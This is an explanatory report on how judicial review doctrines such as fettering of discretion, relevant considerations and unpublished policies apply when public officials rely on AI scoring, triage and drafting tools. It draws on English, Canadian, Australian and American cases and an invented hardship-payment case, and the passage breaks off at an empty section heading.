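# What Judicial Review of Official Discretion Requires of AI Decision Support

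## What do courts review when an official has a discretion, and where does AI enter?

Discretion, in administrative law, is a legal power to choose among outcomes, which a legislature gives to a named official or body. An official handling a claim has no discretion if a statute entitles everyone over 66 to a pension, but does if an agency *may* pay a grant to a person in hardship. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether such a decision was lawful. Courts have long reviewed the decisions of ministers, councils and tribunals, and their doctrines assume that a human being reads the file and makes up their mind. Public bodies now give part of that work to software, which may sort cases, score people, recommend an outcome or write the refusal letter for an official to sign.

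Legislatures give officials discretion because they cannot foresee every case. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, quotes a standard textbook's explanation that there are too many problems of detail, and too many matters that nobody can settle in advance. Courts keep officials within the powers the legislature granted. In *Anisminic* (House of Lords, 1968), Lord Pearce required decision-makers to "confine themselves within the powers specially committed to them". *Jurisdictional Error and Administrative Law Values* (Administrative Law Matters) treats this line as a concern for democracy. When a court strikes down a decision because the official exceeded those powers, it is enforcing Parliament's instructions.

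### Lawfulness and merits

In an appeal on the merits, the body hearing the appeal considers whether the decision was right and can usually replace it with a better one. Judicial review is narrower. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, the official account for the public in England and Wales, describes it as a challenge to the way in which a public body made a decision. The judge will not substitute the "correct" answer, and the public body may make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Judicial review is also a last resort, and Chambers and Partners' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026) explains that claimants must generally exhaust any adequate alternative first, such as a statutory appeal.

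A claimant who proves that an AI tool was wrong about her has not yet proved that the official acted unlawfully. An official who copied the tool's recommendation without considering the case may have acted unlawfully even if the recommendation was good.

The usual English classification of the grounds comes from Lord Diplock's speech in the *GCHQ* case of 1984, about a ban on trade unions at an intelligence agency. He spoke of illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety, as Oxford University Press' *Discretion and deference* recounts. In practice four complaints matter most here:

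- The official acted outside the power, by doing something the statute does not permit or by using the power for the wrong purpose.
- The procedure was unfair, for instance because the official did not hear the person affected or had a stake in the outcome.
- The decision was irrational, meaning that no reasonable authority could have made it (lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* test, after a case of 1947).
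- The official ignored a relevant matter, or relied on an irrelevant one.

Relevance has a technical meaning. An official must weigh a matter if the statute expressly or impliedly requires it, or if leaving it out would be irrational. Oxford University Press's *Substantive fairness* gives this as the rule Lord Scarman accepted in *Findlay*, a House of Lords case about prisoners. Many facts that a kind official would want to know fall outside the rule.

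A claimant who wins usually gets a quashing order, which strips the decision of legal effect, and the court generally sends the matter back for a new decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* lists the other remedies. A mandatory order compels a public body to act, a prohibiting order stops it from doing something it intends to do, and an injunction can do either. A declaration states the law without ordering anyone to do anything. The court can award money only if the claimant also seeks another remedy and has a separate legal basis for the payment, such as false imprisonment or breach of statutory duty. The court can substitute its own decision only where a court or tribunal made the original one, the fault was an error of law, and only one decision was open without that error, so it cannot substitute its own decision for a benefits officer's.

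Remedies are discretionary too, but under the Senior Courts Act 1981 the court must refuse relief if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct, unless reasons of exceptional public interest justify an order. An agency whose officer signed without reading can argue that the software's recommendation was sound and that a careful officer would have followed it. To support that argument, the agency would need evidence of how reliable the tool is on similar cases, which it may not have. A wider discretion also makes it harder to predict what a careful officer would have done.

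### Rules and individual cases in four legal systems

This report draws on cases mainly from England, Australia, Canada and the United States, and on European legislation where it deals with the same problems. The four countries share a common-law tradition and much of their legal vocabulary. The most important difference here is that American courts are more willing to let an agency settle a recurring issue once, by general rule.

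The US Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) shows how far this can go. Americans filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 1981, and more than 250,000 needed a hearing. An applicant who could no longer do her old job counted as disabled only if she also could not do other work that existed in the national economy. Until 1978 the agency relied on vocational experts to testify case by case that suitable jobs existed, and they were often criticized for treating similar people differently. The agency then replaced them with a grid of rules. The judge at the hearing finds the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, and if the combination matches a rule, that rule determines whether suitable jobs exist. Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a bad back and a limited education who could still do light work, and under the grid she was not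 disabled.

The US Supreme Court upheld the grid by dividing the decision into two questions. The agency had to determine what Campbell could still do from evidence at a hearing, because that was a fact about her. It could settle by regulation what jobs existed in the economy, because the answer was the same for everybody. The Court also noted that claimants could offer evidence that the guidelines did not fit them. In *Lopez v Davis*, a 2001 case about early release from prison, the Court confirmed that an agency may resolve issues of general applicability by rule even where a statute calls for individualized determinations, unless Congress has clearly withheld that authority.

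English judges also accept policies, but they start from the individual case. A policy can inform the examination of a case but not replace it. In *Findlay*, as Oxford University Press reports it, the most a prisoner could legitimately expect was that his case would be "examined individually in the light of whatever policy" the minister had lawfully adopted.

It would be easy to read *Heckler* as a licence for scoring tools in America. I doubt it stretches that far.

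The grid had gone through public rulemaking, and the Court treated that chance to test its accuracy as the claimant's protection. A vendor's risk score has normally had no such public test. It also estimates something about the individual, and the Court left that part of the decision to evidence and a hearing.

### Deciding by machine and deciding with one

Sales thinks an agency that wants software to decide cases with no human involved must first ask whether it has the legal power to do so, since Parliament gave the power to decide to a person or body and probably never thought about computers. He thinks this "may not be a significant issue" where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid.

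Decision support is software that sorts, scores, summarises, recommends or drafts while a human formally decides. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) explains that Britain's special data-protection safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. Ordinary judicial review therefore matters more for those decisions.

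The five functions affect an official in different ways. Sorting determines which cases get closer scrutiny, or the order in which officials handle them, and a tool that does this is called a triage tool. Sales gives the example of an algorithm that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Scoring attaches a number or grade to a person or an application. For example, the "visa streaming" tool used by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave visa applicants risk ratings. Summarising shortens the file, which is attractive in planning, where the British government puts a typical housing application at 4,000 pages, but the person who decides may never see what the summary omits.

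A tool that recommends proposes an outcome, and one that drafts writes the justification for it. Courts are acquiring such tools for their own use. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026), Northon Salomão De Oliveira describes systems that summarise evidence, generate sentencing recommendations and draft judgments. A single product may perform all five functions, and they are not sharply separated. A red "high risk" banner at the top of a file is in effect a recommendation, even if the vendor calls it something else.

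### An invented case

Suppose a statute lets a council make hardship payments to tenants who need help with their rent, and gives no right of appeal to a tribunal. The claimant is a cleaner whose hours fell by half in the spring, and she owes three months' rent. She submits her form with bank statements, a tenancy agreement and a hospital letter explaining that she looks after her son on weekdays.

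The council's software puts her file in a slow queue for extra checks, where it sits for five weeks. It also gives her a risk score of 82 out of 100. When a benefits officer opens the file, his screen shows the score, a half-page summary that omits the hospital letter, a recommendation to refuse, and a draft refusal. He has forty files to finish that day. He clicks "approve", and the letter goes out under his name.

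The five-week delay happened before any human had read the file, so she may want to challenge the queue itself. Two changes of address in a year raised her score, but nobody has told her that address changes count, or that a score exists. If the council tells its officers to refuse everyone who scores above 80, the officer may have fettered his discretion by treating the score as binding when the law required him to stay willing to depart from it. Even without such an instruction, if an officer always follows the tool, it is open to question whether he or the company that built it made the decision. It also matters what he and the council needed to find out about the tool's errors before relying on it.

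The official never opened the hospital letter on page nine, so it is unclear whether he considered the applicant's case. The refusal cites "insufficient evidence of need", but the software wrote that phrase, and she may reasonably wonder whether it was ever his reason.

She will also need proof. The system's log shows that the file was open for ninety seconds, and across the council officers follow the recommendation in 97 cases out of 100. Those figures could mean that officers have stopped thinking about the files, or that the cases are easy and the tool is good. Research on how people respond to computer advice is therefore relevant, as is a test of what officers do when a recommendation known to be wrong is planted among the files. His click also matters under statute, because the council will argue that it is the human involvement that takes her case outside the safeguards for automated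 decisions.

### What the old cases can and cannot supply

A court reviewing the benefits officer's click can start from existing case law. Civil servants have always summarised files for ministers, recommended outcomes and drafted letters for signature, so judges have had to say when an official may rely on a policy, an adviser or a prepared draft, and when that reliance amounts to abdicating the decision. Sales reads the cases as holding that an official who takes advice has not delegated the decision, provided the adviser did not dictate it. He also cites a case in which a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" on the advice of others.

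How much further the old law applies is less settled. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to public decisions that use machine learning. Six years later, Sales thought judicial review already had suitable tools in some respects, but expected courts to adapt its concepts and procedures. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), Anca-Monica Ardeleanu argues that the traditional picture of officials as the final decision-makers is increasingly hard to sustain, but that an algorithm, which has no legal standing, cannot hold the authority either.

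The tool is least like a human adviser when nobody can find out why it produced its advice. Sales distinguishes three causes of opacity: a company may keep the workings secret to protect its intellectual property, the people affected may be unable to read code, or the process may be too complex for anyone to follow. A minister who doubts a civil servant's memo can ask its writer to explain it, but the benefits officer has no one to ask. If the tool includes a language model, he can ask it and get a fluent reply, but that reply is more generated text and is not guaranteed to describe what produced the score.

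Scale is a separate difficulty, because a fault in a model can affect every claimant in the same position before anyone notices, whereas a careless adviser affects only the cases they handle. If one decision is unlawful, thousands more may be too. Yet judicial review mostly proceeds one claimant at a time, and Sales notes that the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining claims that involve the same algorithm as a group. In proceedings begun since July 2022, English courts can delay a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect. This could give an agency time to repair a tool, but it helps the agency more than the people it has already refused.

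Opacity also makes it harder to bring a claim at all. In England a claimant must apply promptly, and within three months at most, unless the court extends time. Courts do not ordinarily order disclosure of documents, so she relies on the public body's duty of candour, its obligation to explain the relevant facts to the court. Sales would apply that duty before the claim begins when the challenge concerns an automated system, and would have courts extend time more readily. Sometimes the public body itself may not have the answers. In a 2023 speech, *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia pointed out that there was no effective way to track where Australian departments use automated tools, and cited the failed Robodebt scheme for collecting welfare debts as a warning.

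Software may leave claimants better off in one respect. Sales observes that agencies can build automated systems to leave a good audit trail. A case-management system can record which documents an officer opened, for how long, and whether he changed the draft, whereas a minister's red box kept no record of which papers he had read.

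## When does following a rule, guideline or score become unlawful?

An agency that handles thousands of similar applications needs a policy, and English courts have accepted this for more than a century. But officials act unlawfully if they treat the policy as binding, which is known as fettering their discretion. Fettering is hard to detect from outside, because an official who applies a policy blindly will usually reach the same result as one who applies it with an open mind.

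### A policy as precise as a rule

The leading English case concerned investment grants for gas cylinders. Until 1966 British businesses could claim tax allowances for investment as of right. The Industrial Development Act then replaced them with grants that the Board of Trade "may" make towards new machinery and plant, normally at 20 per cent of the cost. British Oxygen spent more than £4 million over three years on cylinders costing about £20 each, so at least £800,000 in grants was at stake. The Board refused, partly because it paid nothing on any item costing less than £25.

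In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the company argued before the House of Lords that an official with a discretion may not make a rule for himself about how to use it. It relied on a 1919 judgment in which Lord Justice Bankes contrasted an authority that adopts a policy, tells the applicant what it is, hears him, and then decides against him unless his case is exceptional with an authority that resolves never to hear applications of a certain kind.

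Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, found nothing wrong with that passage but would not apply it literally in every case. He saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a policy so precise that one could well call it a rule. He had no objection to that if the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", which did not require an oral hearing. The Board's officers had carefully considered everything the company put to them, and the £25 limit stood.

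The Board's letters sounded rigid. In 1966 it told the company that the limit applied to its equipment "as in all others", and in 1967 it wrote that it would "feel bound" to refuse grants for equipment used mainly for distribution. The Lords gave more weight to how the officers had handled the company's arguments than to this wording.

An applicant's "something new" may be an unusual fact or an argument that the policy is wrong. Lord Reid accepted that officials may sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing a policy. British Oxygen made such an argument when it said that a company buying cylinders in bulk should not lose a grant because each one was cheap. Viscount Dilhorne considered and rejected this because he thought Parliament could not have meant to favour bulk buyers over people who bought fewer of the same article.

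Dilhorne also doubted the duty to listen, thinking it "somewhat pointless and a waste of time" for the Board to consider applications that were bound to fail under its own policy. An agency could make the same argument for automatically refusing an applicant who scores 82 when the limit is 80, without anyone reading the file. On Lord Reid's approach, however, the agency cannot know that an application will fail until someone has checked whether it contains anything new.

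The statute gave the Board unusually wide discretion. Lord Reid found no guidance in it on who should receive a grant, so the minister could adopt almost any limiting rule, unless he acted in bad faith or so unreasonably that he could not genuinely have exercised the discretion at all. Many powers have a clearer purpose, which leaves officials less room to make their own rules.

### Guidelines that harden into tests

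Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a Tamil from northern Sri Lanka, was 16 when his family sent him to live with an uncle in Canada after the Sri Lankan army and police detained and questioned him. Canada refused his refugee claim. He then asked to apply for permanent residence from inside the country, under a statutory provision that lets the minister waive the usual requirements if humanitarian and compassionate considerations justify it. Ministerial guidelines directed officers to look for hardship that was "unusual and undeserved" or "disproportionate", although none of those adjectives appears in the provision.

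The officer accepted a psychologist's diagnosis that he had post-traumatic stress disorder, but wanted more evidence about whether he had sought treatment and whether Sri Lanka could provide it. She considered the discrimination he would probably face there, but required proof that someone would target him personally. She measured each point separately against the adjectives in the guidelines and refused his application.

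In *Kanthasamy v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2015), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada set aside an immigration officer's decision. The majority said officers should treat the guidelines' adjectives for hardship as "instructive but not determinative". By turning them into separate legal tests, the officer had restricted her own discretion, and she never considered whether the evidence as a whole justified relief. "Undeserved" was a particularly poor test for a child, since children rarely if ever deserve hardship. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC loosens test for residency on humanitarian grounds* reports that the court split five to two, and that the majority found she had applied the guidelines so rigidly that she misconstrued them. The two dissenting judges agreed with much of the majority's analysis of the statute but not with its test for granting relief.

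Canada's Federal Court of Appeal had taken a similar view in *Stemijon Investments* (2011), a dispute about tax penalties. The minister's delegate considered only the situations listed in a policy circular, although the statutory power to waive penalties was wider. The court held that a decision resulting from fettered discretion is unreasonable for that reason alone. The taxpayers still lost, because no minister could reasonably have granted relief on the facts of their case.

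The officer in Kanthasamy read the file, but the guidelines confined her because she took her questions about it from them. A scoring template can confine an officer in the same way. Suppose the council's software gives each applicant for a hardship payment separate marks for health, income and housing, and recommends refusal unless at least one mark passes a threshold. An officer could check every mark carefully and still never consider whether a modest fall in income, some rent arrears and a disabled son together amount to need.

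The difference between the two statutes largely explains why British Oxygen lost and Kanthasamy won. The British Act did not indicate which eligible businesses deserved a grant, whereas the Canadian section required officers to consider compassion and the interests of children. The invented council's power to help tenants who need help with their rent is closer to the Canadian one, so the council would need to give some explanation for a cut-off based on anything other than need.

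### The American choice between a rule and an open mind

American agencies may apply rules more rigidly if they first go through a public procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it makes the rule binding. It can issue a statement of policy without doing so, but must then stay open to argument each time it applies the policy. The disability grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* had gone through rulemaking, so the agency could use it to settle what jobs existed.

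Even the grid had exceptions. The US Supreme Court noted that under the regulations a judge would apply a rule only if it accurately described the claimant's abilities, and would not apply the age bands "mechanically in a borderline situation". But such exceptions help only if somebody looks for the facts that trigger them. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, criticised the hearing Carmen Campbell had received. Her claim failed under the grid because the judge found she could do "light work", which can involve lifting 20 pounds, although one doctor had put her limit at 10. She told the judge that she could not lift things, but he did not ask her about it. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge had never explored.

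In *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered when a computer model becomes a rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists types of industrial waste as hazardous, and a company can petition to have its own waste taken off the list. McLouth did so in 1981 for sludge from its steel plant in Trenton, Michigan. The EPA refused in 1986, relying on its "vertical and horizontal spread" (VHS) model.

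A user entered the amount of waste and the concentration of each toxic substance in the liquid that drained from it. The model estimated how much underground water would dilute those substances and predicted their levels at a well. Officials compared the predictions with health standards. The model used "reasonable worst case assumptions" instead of conditions at the actual disposal site, because the agency could not guarantee that those conditions would stay the same. The model predicted significant lead and cadmium contamination from McLouth's sludge.

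McLouth argued that the agency had made the model a binding rule without the required public procedure. The EPA replied that the model was a non-binding policy and only "one of many tools". The court gave this claim little weight. It looked instead at how the agency had described the model in the past and, above all, how it had used it. The agency had written in its decision on McLouth's petition that wastes "must also pass" the model, and that it generally no longer considered comments on the model. Another company, LTV Steel, had argued that the model got dilution wrong for large volumes of waste and did not account for metals diminishing as they moved underground. The agency answered that it would not consider those comments.

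The EPA offered several signs of flexibility, and the court found none of them convincing:

| What the EPA pointed to | How the court answered |
|---|---|
| Its notices called the model "one factor" and not necessarily the only basis for a decision. | The notices also announced that the model "will be used", and the agency's later conduct confirmed that it was binding. |
| Companies could raise factors outside the model if they made a "compelling case". | A rule with exceptions is still a rule. |
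| It had rejected the model's predictions in four of about 100 final decisions. | In three, someone had fed the model faulty data. In the fourth, approval depended on testing each batch of waste with the model. |
| The model covered only 6 of the 11 factors that officials had to consider. | If an agency treats one of two questions as closed, it has a rule on that question. |

The four departures are weak evidence of an open mind, because the agency had corrected the data that went into the model but had shown almost no readiness to rethink the relationship between waste and well water that the model assumed. A log of overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from a system's recommendation, needs the same scrutiny. If a benefits officer notices that the software counted one change of address twice and runs the score again, he has corrected an input without considering whether changes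 of address should count against this tenant at all.

The court sent McLouth's petition back to the EPA. The agency could put the model through public rulemaking, or it could keep the model as a policy and consider challenges to the model itself, as well as to its application, in every case. McLouth did not have to show that its comments would have changed the result. An English claimant is in a harder position, because she can lose her remedy if the result would have been the same.

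In *McLouth*, the agency acted unlawfully because it skipped the public procedure for making a rule, and an American agency can cure that fault by making the rule properly. A British authority must still listen to each new applicant, even if it consulted widely on its policy. But courts in both systems have to find out whether officials treated a question as closed, so an English claimant could look for the same evidence as in *McLouth*: mandatory wording in staff guidance, objections that officials refused to hear, and overrides that only correct data.

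### What consistency is worth

A claimant can suffer from too much discretion as well as too little. Officials may decide on a whim, or treat similar people differently without noticing. Sales points out that immigration and welfare involve so many decisions that no human could check their own reasoning against all the past ones, whereas an automated system can. He thinks courts should consider how far such systems can help apply a policy consistently.

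English law already gives consistency some protection. According to Sales, the UK Supreme Court held in *Mandalia*, a 2015 immigration case, that when the state has adopted a policy on how it will decide applications, a person can in certain circumstances have a right to a decision that follows it. This right is related to but distinct from the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which courts may hold public bodies to their promises. The court has not recognised a general right to equal treatment, which it treated in *Gallaher* (2018) as desirable but not as a free-standing principle of administrative law.

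So an official can act unlawfully by following a policy too rigidly or by ignoring it. The usual way to satisfy both requirements is to start from the policy and depart from it when there is a good reason. Departing from it to the applicant's disadvantage takes more care, since fairness may require officials to hear her first. Sales also quotes an older case in which the court said an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

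An agency that defends its software as consistent should have to show what the software is consistent with. A model trained on past decisions reproduces their patterns, including any that the agency's policy forbids. *Mandalia* would help the agency only if the software applied the policy the agency had adopted. Suppose the council's policy is to pay any tenant whose rent exceeds half her income, and the cleaner meets that condition. If an officer refuses her because of a risk score of 82, *Mandalia* supports her claim against the council, even if the software scores everyone the same way.

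### Cut-offs, defaults and overrides

Sinclair's doctoral thesis, *The application of judicial review doctrines to automated administration* (2025), examines five English doctrines that automation is likely to engage, including fettering. Sinclair finds that some can adapt to automation, while others require things the technology may be unable to provide. For decision support, much depends on details of design and office procedure that a vendor's brochure may omit.

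A score with a cut-off resembles the £25 limit, and a council may be entitled to set one. But it helped the Board of Trade that nobody disputed the price of a cylinder, that the Board had told the company about the limit, and that its officers considered the company's objections. A risk score is an estimate about a person, who may have good grounds to dispute it. The cut-off becomes a fetter if crossing it decides the case, for instance because the software closes every file above 80 or because managers tell officers to refuse those files whatever else they contain.

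A high score is much less objectionable if it only changes how the office handles the file, for example by sending it to a senior officer who reads all of it. Sales suggests that the rule against fettering may confine AI to supporting roles, such as a triage system that raises red flags for a human to examine. He also points out that some decisions call for an evaluative judgment, such as whether someone is "of good character", and in November 2025 he thought AI was not yet well adapted to such judgments. Better models may weaken that objection, but the official would still have to be willing to listen to the applicant.

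A default recommendation is an outcome that stands unless the officer changes it. On Bankes's account, an authority may start from refusal and look for something exceptional, so an English court would probably not object to a default as such. But *Kanthasamy* suggests that if a statute directs officials to help people in need, an officer who helps only in exceptional cases may be applying a stricter test than the legislature chose.

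Defaults can also bind in less obvious ways, as the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002) shows. The case concerned EPA guidance for companies that wanted to use their own methods to clean up PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. A company had to show that its method was safe enough, either by using a default toxicity value of 4.0, which the agency would accept without further justification, or by calculating the cancer risk and a list of other risks separately. The guidance also provided for case-by-case treatment of unusual assessments.

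The D.C. Circuit held that the guidance was binding on its face, so the court did not need a record of rigid use like the one in *McLouth*. Applicants could not propose a third method, and the agency had in effect promised not to question the default value. The provision for unusual assessments made no difference, because the guidance still bound everyone in standard cases. A benefits office would be in a similar position if its manual told staff that nobody would question a refusal that followed the software's recommendation. Officers could still depart from the recommendation in theory, but it would in effect be a rule for ordinary files.

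Requiring an officer to get a manager's approval before overriding the tool is not fettering in itself. Under Lord Reid's test the authority must be willing to listen, and a manager can listen on its behalf. A second opinion may even be sensible before the authority pays money despite a fraud warning.

But someone must be able to make an exception. Sales thinks the use of a tool could be lawful where the human decision-maker exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. If the officer lacks that authority, the council will need to show that the manager had it and looked at the file. Where the statute gives the power to the officer personally, the manager's veto creates a further problem, because the manager may be dictating the decision, as one minister in effect did to another in *Lavender* (1970).

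The effort needed to override a recommendation matters too. An officer might be able to accept one with a single click, but have to fill in a form, wait two days and explain himself at his next appraisal if he overrides it. General Electric similarly argued that the cost, delay and uncertainty of the separate calculation turned the default value in the EPA's guidance into a rule in practice. The court decided the case on other grounds, without ruling on this argument. A claimant can use an unequal burden as evidence of fettering, but these cases do not establish that it is enough by itself.

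Other features are weak evidence of unlawfulness on their own. An agency may publish precise criteria, start from a presumption, ask officers to give reasons for departing from a recommendation, or check overrides for errors, and still listen to applicants. A low number of overrides does not by itself show that the agency has stopped listening, since most of the cases may have been easy.

### Does a model with hundreds of variables already individualise?

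A vendor might answer that fettering is a problem of crude rules. The £25 limit, which the House of Lords upheld, used one fact about each item, whereas a modern model may use 300 facts about each applicant and so treat people far more individually. This argument has some merit. Sales hopes that AI could help the state attend to citizens' individual circumstances, where older rules treated whole categories of people alike.

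The Board of Trade's policy was lawful because officers were willing to listen to objections, not because of the number of facts it used. A policy with one variable can be lawful for the same reason, and even a model with 300 variables can unlawfully fetter officials' discretion if they are not open to argument.

It helps to write the score as a formula:

$$s = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

The *x*'s are the facts recorded about an applicant, and *f* is the calculation that turns them into a score. The facts vary from person to person, but *f* is the same for everyone, so it works as a rule however many facts it uses. The cleaner could object on three grounds. A recorded fact may be wrong, because she moved once and the system counted two moves. A relevant fact may be missing, such as the hospital letter about her son. Or *f* may be unsuitable, because it counts changes of address against tenants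 who moved to find cheaper rent. An agency that will hear only the objection about wrong data is in the same position as the EPA in *McLouth*.

This problem remains even when the model is accurate. Suppose a score of 82 meant that 82 of every 100 applicants with the same recorded facts turned out to be ineligible. The other 18 would be eligible but have the same score, and an officer could identify them only from information the model had not used. Sales makes the related point that a case may always involve relevant factors the algorithm was not trained to handle, and that the official must not refuse to consider them.

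A language model that reads the whole file is a harder case, because nobody has to choose the variables in advance. It might well have found the hospital letter and mentioned it. That would reduce the risk of missing facts, but the council's instructions to the system would still be a policy. If the council instructs it to recommend refusal whenever there are signs of fraud, the applicant needs someone at the council who can hear the argument that the instruction is wrong or should not apply to her.

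Better models make the duty to listen easier to perform. When a tool takes more of the relevant facts into account, fewer applicants will have something new to say, and officers will have more time for those who do.

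## May officials use criteria that the affected person cannot see?

British Oxygen could argue against the £25 limit because the Board of Trade had told the company about it. An applicant who does not know what counts against her cannot tell which facts or arguments to offer, so a duty to listen helps her little. Courts object to hidden criteria for this reason and because nobody outside the office can check whether officials followed them.

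### A detention policy that contradicted the published one

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), usually called *Lumba*. The Immigration Act 1971 lets the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals while arranging to deport them. The Home Office's published policy had favoured release since at least 1991. Before detaining someone, officials needed strong grounds for believing that the person would break the conditions of release, and had to consider all reasonable alternatives.

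In April 2006 the public learned that 1,013 foreign prisoners had left prison before anyone considered deporting them. The Home Secretary then adopted an unpublished policy of detaining almost all such prisoners at the end of their sentences. Caseworkers had no formal guidance on this policy until November 2007, when they received an internal document describing the low-risk offenders they could release. An attached list set out crimes that ruled out release, and almost every foreign prisoner was likely to have committed at least one of them. The department released 15 people between December 2006 and July 2008. Throughout this time, its published policy contained a presumption of release.

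Officials detained Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, in June 2006 after he had served a sentence for wounding, and held him for almost 56 months. They held Kadian Mighty, a Jamaican citizen with a drugs conviction, for 26 months.

In September 2007 Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, told the prime minister in a memo that the border agency had been applying a "near blanket ban on release", regardless of the risk to the public. The Home Office did not reveal the policy in court until May 2008, after a judge had ruled in another detainee's case. The New Law Journal reported that Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment in *Lumba*, found clear evidence that caseworkers had been ordered to conceal the true reason for detention.

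The detention policy broke three legal limits that the government's barrister had accepted by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. Under the rule against fettering, an authority must allow for exceptions to its policy. It must not apply an unpublished policy that contradicts a published one. And it should publish any policy that will inform a discretionary decision if the affected person has a right to make representations, that is, to put her case to the authority.

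The government had conceded the duty to publish, but Lord Dyson explained it anyway because the Court of Appeal had treated publication as no more than good administrative practice. He reasoned that a person has a right to have her case considered under whatever lawful policy the government adopts, and therefore a right to know what that policy is. Some detainees might have qualified for release under the internal guidance if officials had not misclassified their crimes. They could not point out the mistake because they did not know that the classification mattered.

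An authority must publish what an affected person "needs to know in order to make informed and meaningful representations" before the decision. It need not publish drafts or details that make no difference to decisions, and it may keep some policies secret if it has compelling reasons, such as national security. The rule applies beyond detention, since Lord Dyson relied on an earlier judgment about a scheme designed to benefit people. He thought publication at least as important for a scheme that harms them.

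Lumba and Mighty won, but received £1 each. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, six of the nine justices held the Home Secretary liable for false imprisonment, which is a legal wrong even if the victim suffers no loss. But officials would lawfully have detained both men in any event, so a majority found that the unlawful policy had caused them no loss. Three justices disagreed with limiting the award to a nominal sum. The court sent Lumba's case back to the High Court to decide the separate question of whether his detention had lasted unreasonably long.

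The cleaner in the invented case could not sue for false imprisonment, but she would ask the court to quash the refusal. The council would reply that it would have refused her anyway. The case of the misclassified detainees suggests that she could answer that a council that kept its criteria secret cannot easily know what she would have said about them or which of its records she would have corrected.

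The Home Office concealed its policy deliberately, but an agency that uses software can depart from its published policy by accident. If the council's website lists rent, income and caring responsibilities as its criteria, officers who follow a score based largely on changes of address are applying a different policy.

### Published rules that leave the choice open

An authority can also publish its rules and still leave people unable to tell what it will do. The Court of Appeal found this fault in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a challenge to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. Cameras capture the faces of passers-by, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for people on a police watchlist. If the similarity score passes a preset level, the system alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

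Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a public authority to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". People must be able to find the law and reasonably foresee its consequences, and its scope must not depend in practice on the will of whoever applies it. In *Bridges*, the judges accepted that a published local police policy can count as law for this purpose, but they thought the force's policy left individual officers too much choice about whom to look for and where.

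In *Bridges*, the police force could put suspects and people wanted on a warrant on its watchlist, and the court considered those categories objective. But the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. When the judges asked about locations, the force's barrister could not point to any document that specified where officers could use the cameras. One document explained that the police had used them at all types of event because they were testing the technology.

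The court found the policy unlawful even though it thought the effect on Bridges was negligible. He was not on the watchlist, nobody stopped him, and the system almost instantly deleted the data of anyone it did not match.

London's Metropolitan Police, which had more detailed rules, later won a similar case. In February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, after they sued, the force rewrote the policy and removed broad watchlist categories such as "associates" of people already listed.

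In April 2026 the High Court upheld the new policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), finding that it set clear limits on why, where and for whom the police could use the cameras. One permitted use is at "crime hotspots", which the force identifies using a grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, their seriousness and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts for neighbouring hexagons. A hotspot must be in the top quarter of its police area for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. The police may put five categories of people on a hotspot's watchlist. Two depend on the types of crime found there, but the other three, such as people wanted by the courts, do not.

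The police could also use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The claimants thought this was too vague, but the judges understood it as the force's collective knowledge, applied to a specific question about crime rates, rather than one officer's hunch. They knew of no authority entitling the claimants to a breakdown of the judgments that might lead police to choose one place over another. An agency could rely on this ruling to resist a demand for every detail of how it weighs evidence.

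The police won, but the decision leaves some legal questions open. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court considered whether people could foresee how the police would use the cameras, but not whether using them was necessary. The claimants also barely developed their argument about racial discrimination. Thompson is seeking to appeal. In November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would introduce a specific law on police facial recognition, with an independent watchdog and a statutory code of practice.

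*Lumba* and *Bridges* concern opposite faults, but an agency with a scoring tool could commit both. Suppose the council's published policy lets officers order extra checks "where there are concerns". A tenant can learn very little from that phrase, and in practice the software applies precise, unpublished rules to determine which facts count as concerns. She could rely on *Bridges* only if the scoring interfered with her private life or another Convention right, whereas the duty in *Lumba* also exists at common law.

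### Secret formulas in American courts

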